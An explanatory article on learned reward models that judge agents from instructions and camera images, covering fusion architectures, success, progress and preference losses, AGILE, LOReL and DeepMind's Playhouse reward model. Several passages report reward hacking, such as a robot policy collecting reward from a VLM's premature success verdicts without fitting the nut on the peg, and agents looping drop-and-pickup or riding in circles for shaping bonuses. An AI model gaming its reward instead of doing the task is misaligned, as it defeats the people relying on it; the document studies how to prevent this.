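# Learned reward models that judge an agent from an instruction and camera images

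## What the reward model sees, what it returns and how it is trained

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores an agent's behaviour. The models in this field take an instruction in ordinary language and camera images from an agent's attempt to follow it, and return a score for how well the agent did so. Engineers use the scores to train robots, agents in simulated worlds and programs that operate computers. A recorded attempt, from first image to last, is called an episode.

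The need for such a score comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A network called the policy chooses the agent's actions. Those actions earn a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more reward. The designers therefore have to express whatever they want from the agent through the reward. Sometimes one line of code can specify the whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise.

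Writing a reward rule is harder for a robot that moves objects. Programmers often resort to fragile rules, such as one cited in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) that tracks coloured pixels in part of the camera image to detect when an object has reached its place. For everyday requests between people, nobody knows how to write the rule. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of asking an agent "to set a cup down near you". People can phrase this request in countless ways, and an agent can fulfil it or fail in countless ways. The rule would have to ignore the cup's colour and define how near counts as "near".

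The team wrote checks by hand for six narrow tasks with templated instructions, such as putting one named object next to another. Agents trained on those checks did well on the six tasks but struggled when interacting with people. The alternative is to collect human judgements of behaviour and train a network to predict them. Designers can build this reward model badly, but they can also change it. Lambert contrasts this with standard reinforcement learning, which treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment.

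### From pixels and words to a score

Suppose a reward model receives the instruction "put the red cup on the tray" and a single camera frame. An encoder first has to turn both into vectors, the lists of numbers that networks calculate with. *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) does this in about the simplest way that works. It cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 240 squares for a frame of 384 by 640, and multiplies each square's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers. For the text, it uses a learned table that holds one vector of the same length for each word or piece of a word. It then adds numbers to each vector to mark its position and whether it came from the image or the text. Most other systems use far more computation on the image at this stage.

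At this point the model has vectors for "red" and vectors for the patch of the image where the cup is, and nothing connects them. Fusion is the step that does, and in nearly all current systems it runs on attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the transformer network. Each vector yields three others: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "red", the network multiplies its query with the key of every patch and every word, which gives one matching score each. It divides the scores by a constant to keep them in a workable range, turns them into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

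Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. If three patches have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the new vector for "red" consists mostly of what the first patch contained. In a well-trained network that patch is the one with something red in it. A dozen or more layers of this, each with several attention calculations side by side, produce vectors that depend on the image and the instruction together.

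Designers disagree about how early a reward model should combine the image and the instruction. The option that needs the least computation keeps them separate until the end. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders trained on images and their captions, turns the whole image into one vector and the whole text into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The instruction is encoded only once, and each new frame then takes one pass through the image encoder. But a single angle can capture very little about how the image and text relate. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the product of CLIP's two vectors for NLVR2, a test of whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, it reached 50.99 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

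A reward model that scores images by the cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text vectors may have limits that more data cannot remove. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) assumes ideal encoders and proves that if cosine similarity captures which objects an image contains, it cannot also capture which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, or negation. The proof first shows that the vector for a scene with two objects must be a sum of the vectors for each object. If attributes add up in the same way, a red cup beside a blue bowl gets the same vector as a blue cup beside a red bowl. The setting is idealised, but the errors it predicts would be especially harmful for an agent that follows instructions. The paper's remedy keeps the similarities between every word and every image patch and trains a small network to compute a score from them, which restores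 some fusion of text and image.

A multi-modal transformer lets words and image patches attend to each other throughout. ViLT does this from its first layer, while the reward model that DeepMind trained for its simulated Playhouse world first passes the images through a heavier image encoder. The drawback is that the model must do a full pass over the instruction and image for every new frame.

Most of the reward models of 2026 start instead from a vision-language model (VLM), a large network pretrained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures and video. One example is Qwen3-VL, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). Its vision encoder produces a grid of image vectors. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of the grid into one vector of the length that the language model uses for words. The language model then runs attention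 over image vectors and words in one sequence. For video, a written timestamp precedes each group of frames. Training first updated only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens (words, word pieces and image vectors), and then all three parts, on roughly two trillion more. A reward model built on a VLM does not need robot data to learn what a cup looks like, but it still has to learn what a finished task looks like. In January 2026, *RoboReward* (2026) found VLMs far weaker at judging robot behaviour than at judging ordinary images or text.

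The reward head is the small set of final layers that turns the fused vectors into a score. It can be as small as one linear layer, as in ViLT, whose matching head takes a single summary vector and outputs match or no match. In training, Kim and colleagues replaced the correct image with a wrong one half of the time so that the head would learn to reject mismatched pairs. Reward models depend heavily on such pairs, which are called negative examples. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds extra learned tokens to a Qwen3-VL model's input and attaches heads to the output vectors at those positions. Other systems add no head. *VLAW* (2026), for example, uses the probability that its VLM assigns to the word "yes".

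### The three outputs and their losses

A loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label, and training reduces it. The right loss depends on what the head returns.

The plainest output is a probability p that the episode succeeded. With a label s of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

When the head outputs a success probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 if the episode succeeded and 2.30 if it failed, so confident mistakes dominate training.

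A progress score estimates how much of the task is done, usually from 0 to 1. The obvious way to train a model to predict it is regression, which penalises the squared distance between estimate and label. But if a frame is equally likely to come from 20 percent or 80 percent of the way through a task, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 50 percent, which is wrong in either case. Several recent models therefore divide the range into bins and train a classifier over them with cross-entropy, so that the output can have two peaks. A label that falls between two bins is split according to how close it is to each, so 0.43 counts as 70 percent "0.4" and 30 percent "0.5".

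Bins solve only part of the problem, because the weights on them must still be converted into one number. Robometer takes the weighted average of its ten bins, which merges the two peaks again. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead picks the peak closest to the estimate for the previous frame.

The easiest way to label progress is to give frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames the value t/T, as Robometer does. However, this rule counts a robot as making progress even when it stands still for ten seconds. Wang and colleagues instead had their data marked by hand, so their labels follow the boundaries between stages of the task and fall during stretches where an annotator marked an error.

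The last of the three outputs is a preference between two episodes. People often find it easier to tell which of two attempts went better than to grade either. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each episode has a hidden utility U and that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(U(A) − U(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The network computes U for both episodes, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the episode that the person chose. If U(A) = 1.5 and U(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability of A being preferred is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A. If they preferred B, it is 1.31, and training pushes U(B) up relative to U(A) until it is the higher of the two. The probability depends only on the difference, so utilities of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 0.73. A model trained purely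 on preferences can therefore rank attempts without having any fixed level that means "done". Robometer's preference head instead receives both episodes at once and returns the probability directly, with binary cross-entropy as the loss. Its preferences are not guaranteed to be consistent, and it could in principle rate A over B, B over C and C over A.

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outputs of such models slightly differently. It groups success and progress as scores for a state and counts preferences as rankings. It adds models that predict only the change between two moments, and systems in which a language model writes the reward as program code.

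### One image, a sequence or a comparison

The survey also classifies what goes in. The goal may come as language, as a picture or demonstration of the desired result, or as a formal condition. The evidence about the agent's behaviour comes in four forms:

| Evidence | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One image | Fast enough to score while the agent acts | Contains no history |
| A sequence of images | Shows what has already happened | Costs more computation; a whole episode exists only once it is over |
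| A comparison of two states or episodes | Shows change directly | Small errors add up along a chain of comparisons |
| Direct access to simulator variables or code | Precise | Rarely available in the real world |

History matters because a single frame may not show how far a task has progressed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick up and place several objects. The first pick and the second can look nearly identical, though one comes at the start of the job and the other in the middle. A better encoder can't separate two identical frames, because they contain no information about which came first.

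A window of recent frames helps only if it includes the decisive event. Wang and colleagues therefore give their model a running memory of eight vectors per camera, which the model updates with each new frame. They tested it on 3,156 real robot episodes of parcel handling and medicine-bottle scanning. In many of the scanning episodes, the robot dropped a bottle or grasped nothing and then recovered. The system, which combines the memory with bins and peak-picking, tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier progress model.

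### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Researchers usually test a reward model on stored episodes by counting how often it agrees with human labels. Agreement is reasonable to measure, but it isn't enough to show that a policy can learn from the rewards. If a policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a reward model that always returns 0 is right 99 percent of the time, yet the policy learns nothing from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that learning is slow when the rewards for a policy's own attempts barely vary, however accurate the reward model is. Since different policies make different attempts, the best reward model for one may be a poor choice for another.

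Some reward model errors are harmless or even helpful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre behaviour that it already produces often. A reward model that wrongly gives such behaviour a low score then speeds up learning. Errors on behaviour that the policy almost never produces are close to harmless, although the proof's probability threshold for "almost never" shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The proofs cover very simple policies and the experiments used language models, not robots, but the results are still a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure.

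A false positive is a high score for an episode that did not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative is a low score for one that did. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of false positives. The instructions "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their cosine similarity is high even though their outcomes have little in common. In another example, an agent collects the reward for "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" after only picking up the tool.

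False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports an experiment in which correct rewards were flipped at random, and learning tolerated missing rewards far better than undeserved ones. Huang and colleagues found the same in simulated games and navigation tasks. Part of the reason is that failures can far outnumber successes. If a policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and the reward model recognises every success but wrongly passes 5 percent of failures, about five of every six rewards go to failures.

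Engineers can make a reward model accept fewer failures by letting it reject more successes. *VLAW* found that its VLM accepted too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no, so it counts an episode as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. Gumbsch and colleagues reword the instruction until the VLM's verdicts fit a few demonstrations, weighting the true negative rate (the share of failures correctly rejected) a hundred times as heavily as the true positive rate (the share of successes correctly accepted). Too heavy a weighting can produce a model that always returns 0. Their search sometimes got stuck on this result and rarely recovered, so they run it several times from different starting points.

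Without the rewording, their VLM often reported success while the robot was still lifting the object. A policy trained on those judgments to fit a nut onto a peg earned more and more reward but never completed the task. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through errors in the reward model rather than by following the instruction. The term is often used more broadly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also applies it to agents that exploit bugs in their environment under a sensible reward, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

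*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true one. A stand-in is called unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. An imperfect stand-in meets this condition across all policies that choose actions with some randomness only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless. The condition is easier to meet for a restricted set of policies, so a reward model's safety depends on which behaviours training can reach.

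## AGILE and LOReL: the first classifiers of whether an instruction was carried out

Many arrangements satisfy the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can lie anywhere and face any direction, and the blue blocks can be anywhere. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on examples of finished arrangements instead of writing a rule to cover them all. They called the method AGILE, for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples. To their knowledge, AGILE and the concurrent *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) were the first to learn rewards for instructions directly from pixels.

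### Negatives from the policy's own behaviour

AGILE's reward model takes an instruction and one picture of the world, and returns the probability that the picture shows a goal state, which is a state that fulfils the instruction. Its positive examples come from a fixed collection of instructions paired with pictures of goal states, so nobody has to demonstrate how to reach those states.

The negative examples are states the policy reaches as it acts. Each state goes into a buffer with the instruction the policy was following, and the reward model trains on these pairs as failures, using binary cross-entropy loss. The policy earns a reward of 1 at each step where the reward model's probability exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Both networks train at the same time, so when the policy reaches a state that wrongly earns reward, that state can become a negative example. A fixed set of negatives can't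 do this, because nobody knows beforehand which of these states a policy will reach. In 2026, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* applied the same idea and got better robot policies by updating the reward model on new episodes than by keeping it fixed.

Bahdanau and colleagues adapted AGILE's training loop from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method by Ho and Ermon that trains a network to distinguish a learner's behaviour from an expert's. GAIL's network takes both states and actions as input. AGILE's leaves out the actions, so it rewards what the agent achieved regardless of how it did so.

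A problem arises when the policy gets good, because its successes also go into the buffer labelled as failures. For any image, the classifier's loss is lowest when its output equals the share of positive labels among similar examples. If a finished layout appears equally often among the goal examples and the negatives, that output is 0.5, and AGILE gives a reward only above 0.5. If the policy repeats one layout so often that it is more common among the negatives than among the goal examples, the output falls below 0.5 and the policy gets no reward for completing the task that way.

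AGILE's remedy is a crude filter. It ranks the buffered states by the reward model's current score, discards the highest-scoring ones as probable successes, and uses only the rest as negative training examples. Keeping just the lowest-scoring 25 percent worked best. With larger shares, early learning was faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. The filter also discards high-scoring failures, which are the most useful negatives for training the reward model. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning the share for each task.

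In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, including Bahdanau, measured how much the mislabelled successes hurt an agent's performance in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They adapted GAIL to instructions and trained one agent with all of its episodes as negatives. For a second agent, they used the environment's true reward only to remove the successes from the negatives. With about 2,000 demonstrations, the first agent succeeded 52.3 percent of the time and the second 99.5 percent.

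Real applications have no true reward, so Żołna and colleagues also tried swapping the instructions. An episode in which the agent went to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball". They trained on these swapped pairs as negatives and added a second classifier that learned to tell finished from unfinished demonstrations. The combined method reached 98.9 percent on the same task. On a harder task, putting one named object next to another, it reached 98.2 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for removing the true successes.

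If a swapped instruction names an object that isn't in the room, the classifier can reject the pair without using any information about what the agent did. And if the negatives include none of the policy's behaviour, the policy can exploit classifier errors that training doesn't correct. Żołna and colleagues tested this by swapping instructions only on expert demonstrations, without a second classifier. On the put-next task, with the full set of demonstrations, success fell to 53.1 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for the uncorrected method. They suspect that the agent was exploiting the classifier. The policy's own episodes therefore seem worth keeping in the training data, as long as they are labelled correctly.

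*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) instead treats the agent's episodes as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures. The training method assumes that some fraction of the episodes are successes and subtracts the successes' expected contribution from the loss, so it doesn't need to identify which episodes succeeded.

### What AGILE learned on a small grid

AGILE's world is a five-by-five grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent can move around and pick up and put down blocks. The reward model receives the grid as a colour image of 56 by 56 pixels. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image, turns this into a grid of feature vectors.

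Fusion works by feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, and not by attention. The instruction sets a multiplier and an offset for every feature:

h′ = ReLU((1 + γ) ⊙ (W ∗ h) + β)

Here W ∗ h is the output of a convolution, γ and β are numbers that come from the instruction, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The word "red" can amplify features that respond to red and suppress others. In the main version, each word has its own γ and β, and the network's layout follows the grammar of the instruction. For "put a red circle north of a blue square", one branch applies "circle" and then "red", another applies "square" and then "blue", and a "north" module joins them. The reward head takes the largest value of each feature across the grid and passes these values through one hidden layer to get a probability. A second version uses a recurrent network to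 read the instruction as a sequence of words and doesn't require a grammar.

The first task had 990 instructions about spatial relations. These were simple enough that the team could also write the true reward and compare agents trained on it with those trained with AGILE. Policies trained with AGILE succeeded in 99.5 percent of episodes, or 97.5 percent with the grammar-free network. A standard agent trained on the true reward learned more slowly and needed an extra training objective to reach 99.9 percent.

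Surprisingly, the policy learned faster from the learned reward than from the true one. Bahdanau and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's early false positives. During the first 20 million steps, its false positive rate was 20 to 50 percent, which gave the policy something to learn from before it could finish a task. False positives usually do more harm than false negatives, but these didn't last, and with the 25 percent filter the reward model's accuracy later peaked at 99.5 percent.

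In the next experiment, the policy did as well on a tenth of the instructions, held out from all training, as it did on the rest. This is limited evidence of generalization because the whole language has only about a dozen words. The held-out instructions were new combinations of familiar words, and the network already had a module for each word. It would have had no module for an unknown word.

To test whether the reward model could be reused, the team made every red square immovable after training. Nearly all the instructions were still achievable, but often not in the way the policy had learned, and success on instructions about red squares fell from 98 to 52 percent. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy on its scores in the changed world, and success rose to 69.3 percent. Fu and colleagues argued for the same advantage in more realistic visual environments, where their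 learned rewards carried over to new tasks and scenes while a policy trained directly on language did poorly. AGILE's test, however, changed only the physics. A red circle above a blue square looked the same as before, so the reward model never had to judge an unfamiliar kind of image.

Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward function for the block arrangements, such as lines, circles and snakes. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct final states in total, and the reward model was given 100,000 of them. People judged the final states of 200 episodes by eye and found the right shape in 58 percent. The agent succeeded 92 percent of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, but only 24 percent of the time when four blocks of another colour were in the way. The team reports that the agent usually headed towards the right shape but couldn't get around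 the obstacles.

AGILE also needed many goal examples. On the spatial task, 8,000 gave about 60 percent success, and the best results took around 130,000. A program can easily draw that many images, but with a real camera, people would have to find or label them, and the reward model would have to handle changes in viewpoint and the agent's own body appearing in the shot. Bahdanau and colleagues left these problems to future work.

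### Labelling robot recordings after the fact

LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning) gets its examples from existing recordings. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) started with many robot episodes, including poor ones that the robot had collected by itself. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe what the robot had done. If a worker writes "open the right drawer", the episode becomes a positive example for that instruction. Nobody has to set up a scene that shows the goal achieved, and even an aimless episode is useful if something happened in it.

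LOReL's reward model is a classifier that takes the first image of the episode, the current image and the instruction. It estimates whether the change between the two images completes the instruction. It needs both images because an instruction like "move the stapler" describes a change, and a single picture of a stapler on a desk doesn't show whether anyone moved it. AGILE uses only one image, which is enough for an instruction that describes a state, such as "a red circle north of a blue square". LOReL processes the instruction with DistilBERT, a compact language model pretrained on ordinary writing, and keeps it frozen.

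Because the data is fixed, LOReL can't take negatives from the behaviour it will judge. It makes them from the recordings in two ways. One way is to pair an episode with the instruction from another, much like the swaps in BabyAI. These negatives can be too easy. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, point out that a model can partly match captions to videos by checking which objects are in the scene, without working out whether the task succeeded.

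The other way to create negative examples is to keep the instruction and swap the two images. An episode of a drawer opening then becomes one of a drawer closing, still labelled "open the drawer" but now as a failure. The objects are identical, so the classifier has to learn the direction of the change. The real robot succeeded 66 percent of the time with the flipped negatives and 36 percent without them.

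Flipping doesn't suit every instruction. Moving a stapler in either direction satisfies "move the stapler", so the flipped version is a success labelled as a failure. AGILE also labelled some successes as failures, but for a different reason. Later work still uses the technique. When Liang and colleagues removed Robometer's training strategies one at a time, performance fell most without rewound videos, which show the robot's work being undone. Zhang and colleagues caution that artificial failures should be physically plausible, because implausible ones introduce artefacts that can be exploited.

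LOReL uses a planner to choose actions based on the score. A second network, trained on the same kind of recordings, predicts the images that would follow from a sequence of actions. The planner samples many sequences, scores their predicted outcomes with the classifier, samples more sequences near the best ones, and carries out the sequence with the best score. Only the score depends on the instruction, so LOReL uses the same predictor for every instruction.

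Nair and colleagues compared LOReL with giving the robot a picture of the goal and with training a policy to imitate the recordings, with their labels as input. LOReL beat both by more than 25 percent on their manipulation tasks. Imitation is a poor fit for such data because it copies the aimless motion as well as the useful part, whereas planning only requires a way to judge which outcomes satisfy the instruction. The 66 percent success rate on the real robot, a Franka Emika Panda arm, was measured on instructions like "open the right drawer" and "move the stapler".

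The LOReL experiments also tested reworded instructions for the simulated tasks, including ones with verbs and nouns missing from the training labels and ones that people had phrased freely. A frozen, pretrained text encoder should help here because it already places words of similar meaning near each other, and LOReL could still carry out reworded commands. But every rewording referred to one of the same few tasks, so the test shows some tolerance for synonyms but can't establish whether the score drops when a small change of wording changes the meaning. Benchmarks now check this by pairing the same video with a different instruction.

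LOReL's real-world evidence comes from one robot and a handful of tasks, which left it unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. Alakuijala and colleagues retrained it on 40 simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and tested it on six unseen ones. Policies that received only a signal for completing the task succeeded 41 percent of the time. Adding LOReL's score raised this to 59 percent, and adding the score from their own model, which looks at frames from the whole episode, raised it to 72 percent. Each figure has an error margin of around ten points. The gap between the two models was much wider when they had to pick the one successful attempt out of six on unseen tasks. LOReL was right 36 percent of the time and the newer model 80 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

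Transferring the model to a new robot was harder than transferring it to a new task. Alakuijala and colleagues also trained their model on 698,000 real episodes from many different robots and then used it in the Meta-World simulator. Across 25 tasks, it raised average success from 58 to 63 percent, compared with 78 percent for a version trained on recordings from the simulator.

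## DeepMind's Playhouse reward model: a multi-modal transformer trained on human marks

AGILE and LOReL both estimate whether an agent has completed its instruction. That estimate alone gives the agent little to learn from when a task takes many steps. In the Playhouse, DeepMind's simulated house, people spent about 39 seconds on each instruction. In November 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team published a reward model that scores an attempt while it is still going on. It learned to do this from moments that people had marked as progress or setbacks.

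In a five-minute Playhouse episode, two players control avatars in a randomly arranged set of rooms full of furniture and toys. One player, the setter, gives instructions and asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. The setter might request a row of yellow fruits or ask what colour the footrest is, so the reward model has to judge answers as well as actions. Researchers later used the same house to test frozen and contrastively trained image-text models as rewards.

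### The network, part by part

The reward model is DeepMind's agent network with one extra output. Most of the details come from *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021). The network in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has the same base design but eight transformer layers instead of four.

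Each camera frame is 96 by 72 pixels. Twenty convolution layers, arranged in ResNet blocks, turn the frame into a grid of 24 by 18 vectors with 512 numbers each, or one vector for every four-by-four square of pixels. Each block adds its input back to its output, so it only has to learn a correction. The agent did worse when the team shrank the grid to 6 by 5. It also did worse when the team replaced the ResNet blocks with ViLT's method of cutting the frame straight into patches. The team ran both tests on the agent, not the reward model, but the two networks process images in the same way.

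The network represents text with a learned table of 4,000 word pieces, each with one vector. It learns these vectors from what people said in the Playhouse, whereas LOReL used a language model already trained on ordinary writing. As a result, the 2021 agent couldn't handle a noun or verb that was missing from its training data. It needed up to 12 hours of new play with a drum before it could handle drums, and about an hour of demonstrations to learn what "clear the table" means. A reward model with the same kind of table presumably has the same weakness.

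The multi-modal transformer combines the 432 image vectors with the word vectors and two extra learned vectors that collect a summary. Only the word and summary vectors produce queries. The image vectors supply only keys and values, so information flows from the image into the words but not back. An instruction of eight word pieces gives 10 queries and 442 keys, or 4,420 matching scores per attention calculation. If every vector produced a query, there would be 195,364. After the last layer, the network joins the two summary vectors to an average of all the vectors that produced queries, giving 1,536 numbers.

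Those numbers describe a single moment, so they next go into an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from each moment to the next and learns what to keep and what to overwrite. One setter told the agent to put a paper roll in the bathtub and then lift the soap, and a model can't judge from the last frame alone whether the agent did this.

The reward head is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a short stack of fully connected layers. Its single output is the utility U of the episode so far.

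The team copied the network's starting weights from an agent it had trained by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the action that a human player took at each moment of a recording. The 2021 recordings covered nearly three years of play between people, with about 780,000 different instructions. The weights are easy to copy because the agent and the reward model have the same layout. Copying them probably also saves human effort. A network can hardly predict that a player will turn towards the duck unless it can find the duck in the image, so the marks only have to teach it what counts as progress.

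The agent also needs to start from imitation. Without it, agents move at random and speak nonsense, according to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022). People can barely interact with such an agent and have almost no progress to mark.

### What people marked, and why within one episode

Raters watched recorded episodes from the solver's viewpoint. They could skip backwards and forwards, and clicked on moments where the solver made progress or slipped back. A positive mark meant that the solver had completed the instruction or come closer to doing so, and a negative mark meant that it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the guidelines gave picking up the duck and entering the bedroom as examples of progress. Picking up anything else called for a negative mark. In a wrong-object failure,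 the agent does the instructed action to an object that the instruction did not name. Raters who followed these guidelines would give this failure a negative mark as soon as the agent grasped the wrong object.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had a single rater. Some recordings showed two people playing together and others showed a person with an agent. In a third kind, a second person watched the agent, took over its avatar when it was failing, and then handed control back. The third kind is especially useful because the mistake and its correction appear in the same episode.

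Bradley-Terry models usually learn from comparisons of two separate attempts. That works if the attempts are alike, but two Playhouse episodes can differ in room, conversation and task. The team could have started both attempts from the same situation, but long interactions would still diverge, and a real robot's surroundings are hard to reset. So the team compared moments within one episode instead. If a rater placed a positive mark between two moments, the team took this to mean that the rater preferred the later one. It calls the result an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model.

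Comparing whole attempts remains practical where tasks are short and well defined. For its later game-playing agent, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind used a set of tasks that each had a fixed instruction and starting state. Raters judged success with a yes or no and compared pairs of attempts side by side. DeepMind used their judgements to calibrate reward models.

Large pretrained models may already be able to compare situations within a task. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked seven of them which of two situations was further along in the same household or science task. Without training for this, the models were right 92.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both test worlds are simple and highly structured, but the result suggests that a network starting from such a model might need far fewer than five million marks.

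### The loss, with numbers

Training takes an episode and goes through all pairs of moments t₁ and t₂, with t₂ the later one. The network computes a utility for each, u₁ and u₂. The loss for the pair depends on the marks that lie between them:

| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −log sigmoid(u₂ − u₁) |
| Only negative | −log sigmoid(u₁ − u₂) |
| None | C × (u₂ − u₁)² |
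| Both kinds | The pair is ignored |

Suppose the instruction is "put the red cup on the tray". The network's utility is 0.2 at the start and 1.0 after the agent picks up the cup, and a rater marks the pickup as progress. The difference is 0.8, its sigmoid is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the utility had fallen by 0.8 instead, the loss would have been 1.17. Then the agent drops the cup, the rater places a negative mark, and the utility falls to 0.6. For this pair, u₁ − u₂ is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51, so training will push the utility after the drop further down. The start and the moment after the drop have one mark of each kind between them. That pair contributes nothing to the loss, because the marks don't show whether the agent is better off than when it began.

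Now suppose the agent wanders about and no rater marks anything, but the utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The loss is the squared difference, 0.09, times the constant C, which sets how heavily unmarked stretches count. Without this term, the utility could rise steadily between marks and still satisfy every comparison, and an agent would then earn reward for waiting. The term penalises any change over an unmarked stretch, so to keep the loss low, the utility has to stay flat there and jump close to a positive mark.

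Fourteen marks can produce many pairs under this scheme, since 50 moments form 1,225 pairs. But the pairs overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 1,225 independent opinions.

The loss does not weight marks by importance. Picking up the cup and putting it on the tray each count as one positive mark, even though only the second completes the task.

### Reward as a change in utility

Since the loss depends only on differences in utility, the level of U means little by itself. The team rewards the agent for the change at each step:

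rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Here xₜ stands for all the images and dialogue up to time t. Adding up the rewards over an episode of T steps gives

[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] + [U(x₂) − U(x₁)] + … + [U(x_T) − U(x_{T−1})] = U(x_T) − U(x₀)

When the rewards are added up, every utility except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Suppose the agent picks up the cup, drops it, picks it up again and puts it on the tray, and the utility starts at 0.2 and becomes 1.0, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8 after these steps. The rewards are +0.8, −0.4, +0.4 and +0.8. They add up to 1.6, the same as if the agent had never dropped the cup, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a step and redoing it.

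If the agent were rewarded for progress with no penalty for losing it, then in the cup example it would earn 0.4 each time it dropped the cup and picked it up again, and it could repeat this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that are not differences in a single underlying quantity, which they called a potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, gave agents in small grid worlds a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, and none of their 20 runs learned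 the task.

The Playhouse reward avoids that mistake, but two complications remain. One is that U depends on the whole history of the episode, not just on where the cup is now. Suppose the second pick-up takes the utility to 1.2 instead of 1.0. The total reward then rises, because it is the last utility minus the first, and the agent could keep raising it by dropping the cup and picking it up again. The loss does not directly prevent this. Marks of both kinds fall between the two pick-ups, so training ignores that pair of moments, even though their utilities should be equal.

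The other complication is discounting. The cancellation is exact only if all rewards count equally, and the team trained its agent with a discount factor γ of 0.96, which makes each reward worth 4 percent less for every step of delay. Dropping the cup then costs 0.4 at once, while picking it up 20 steps later earns back only 0.18. For an episode that goes on indefinitely, the discounted total works out as

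−U(x₀) + (1 − γ)[U(x₁) + γU(x₂) + γ²U(x₃) + …]

So the agent gains by reaching a state of high utility early and staying there. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, point out that this can make an agent leave a task nearly finished when the last step might go wrong. Their robots instead receive γU(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ), plus a separate reward of 1 for completing the task. The discounted sum of the first term is −U(x₀) whatever the agent does, so only the completion reward affects which behaviour is best. On three real-world tasks, average success was 85.0 percent with this reward and 41.3 percent without the correction.

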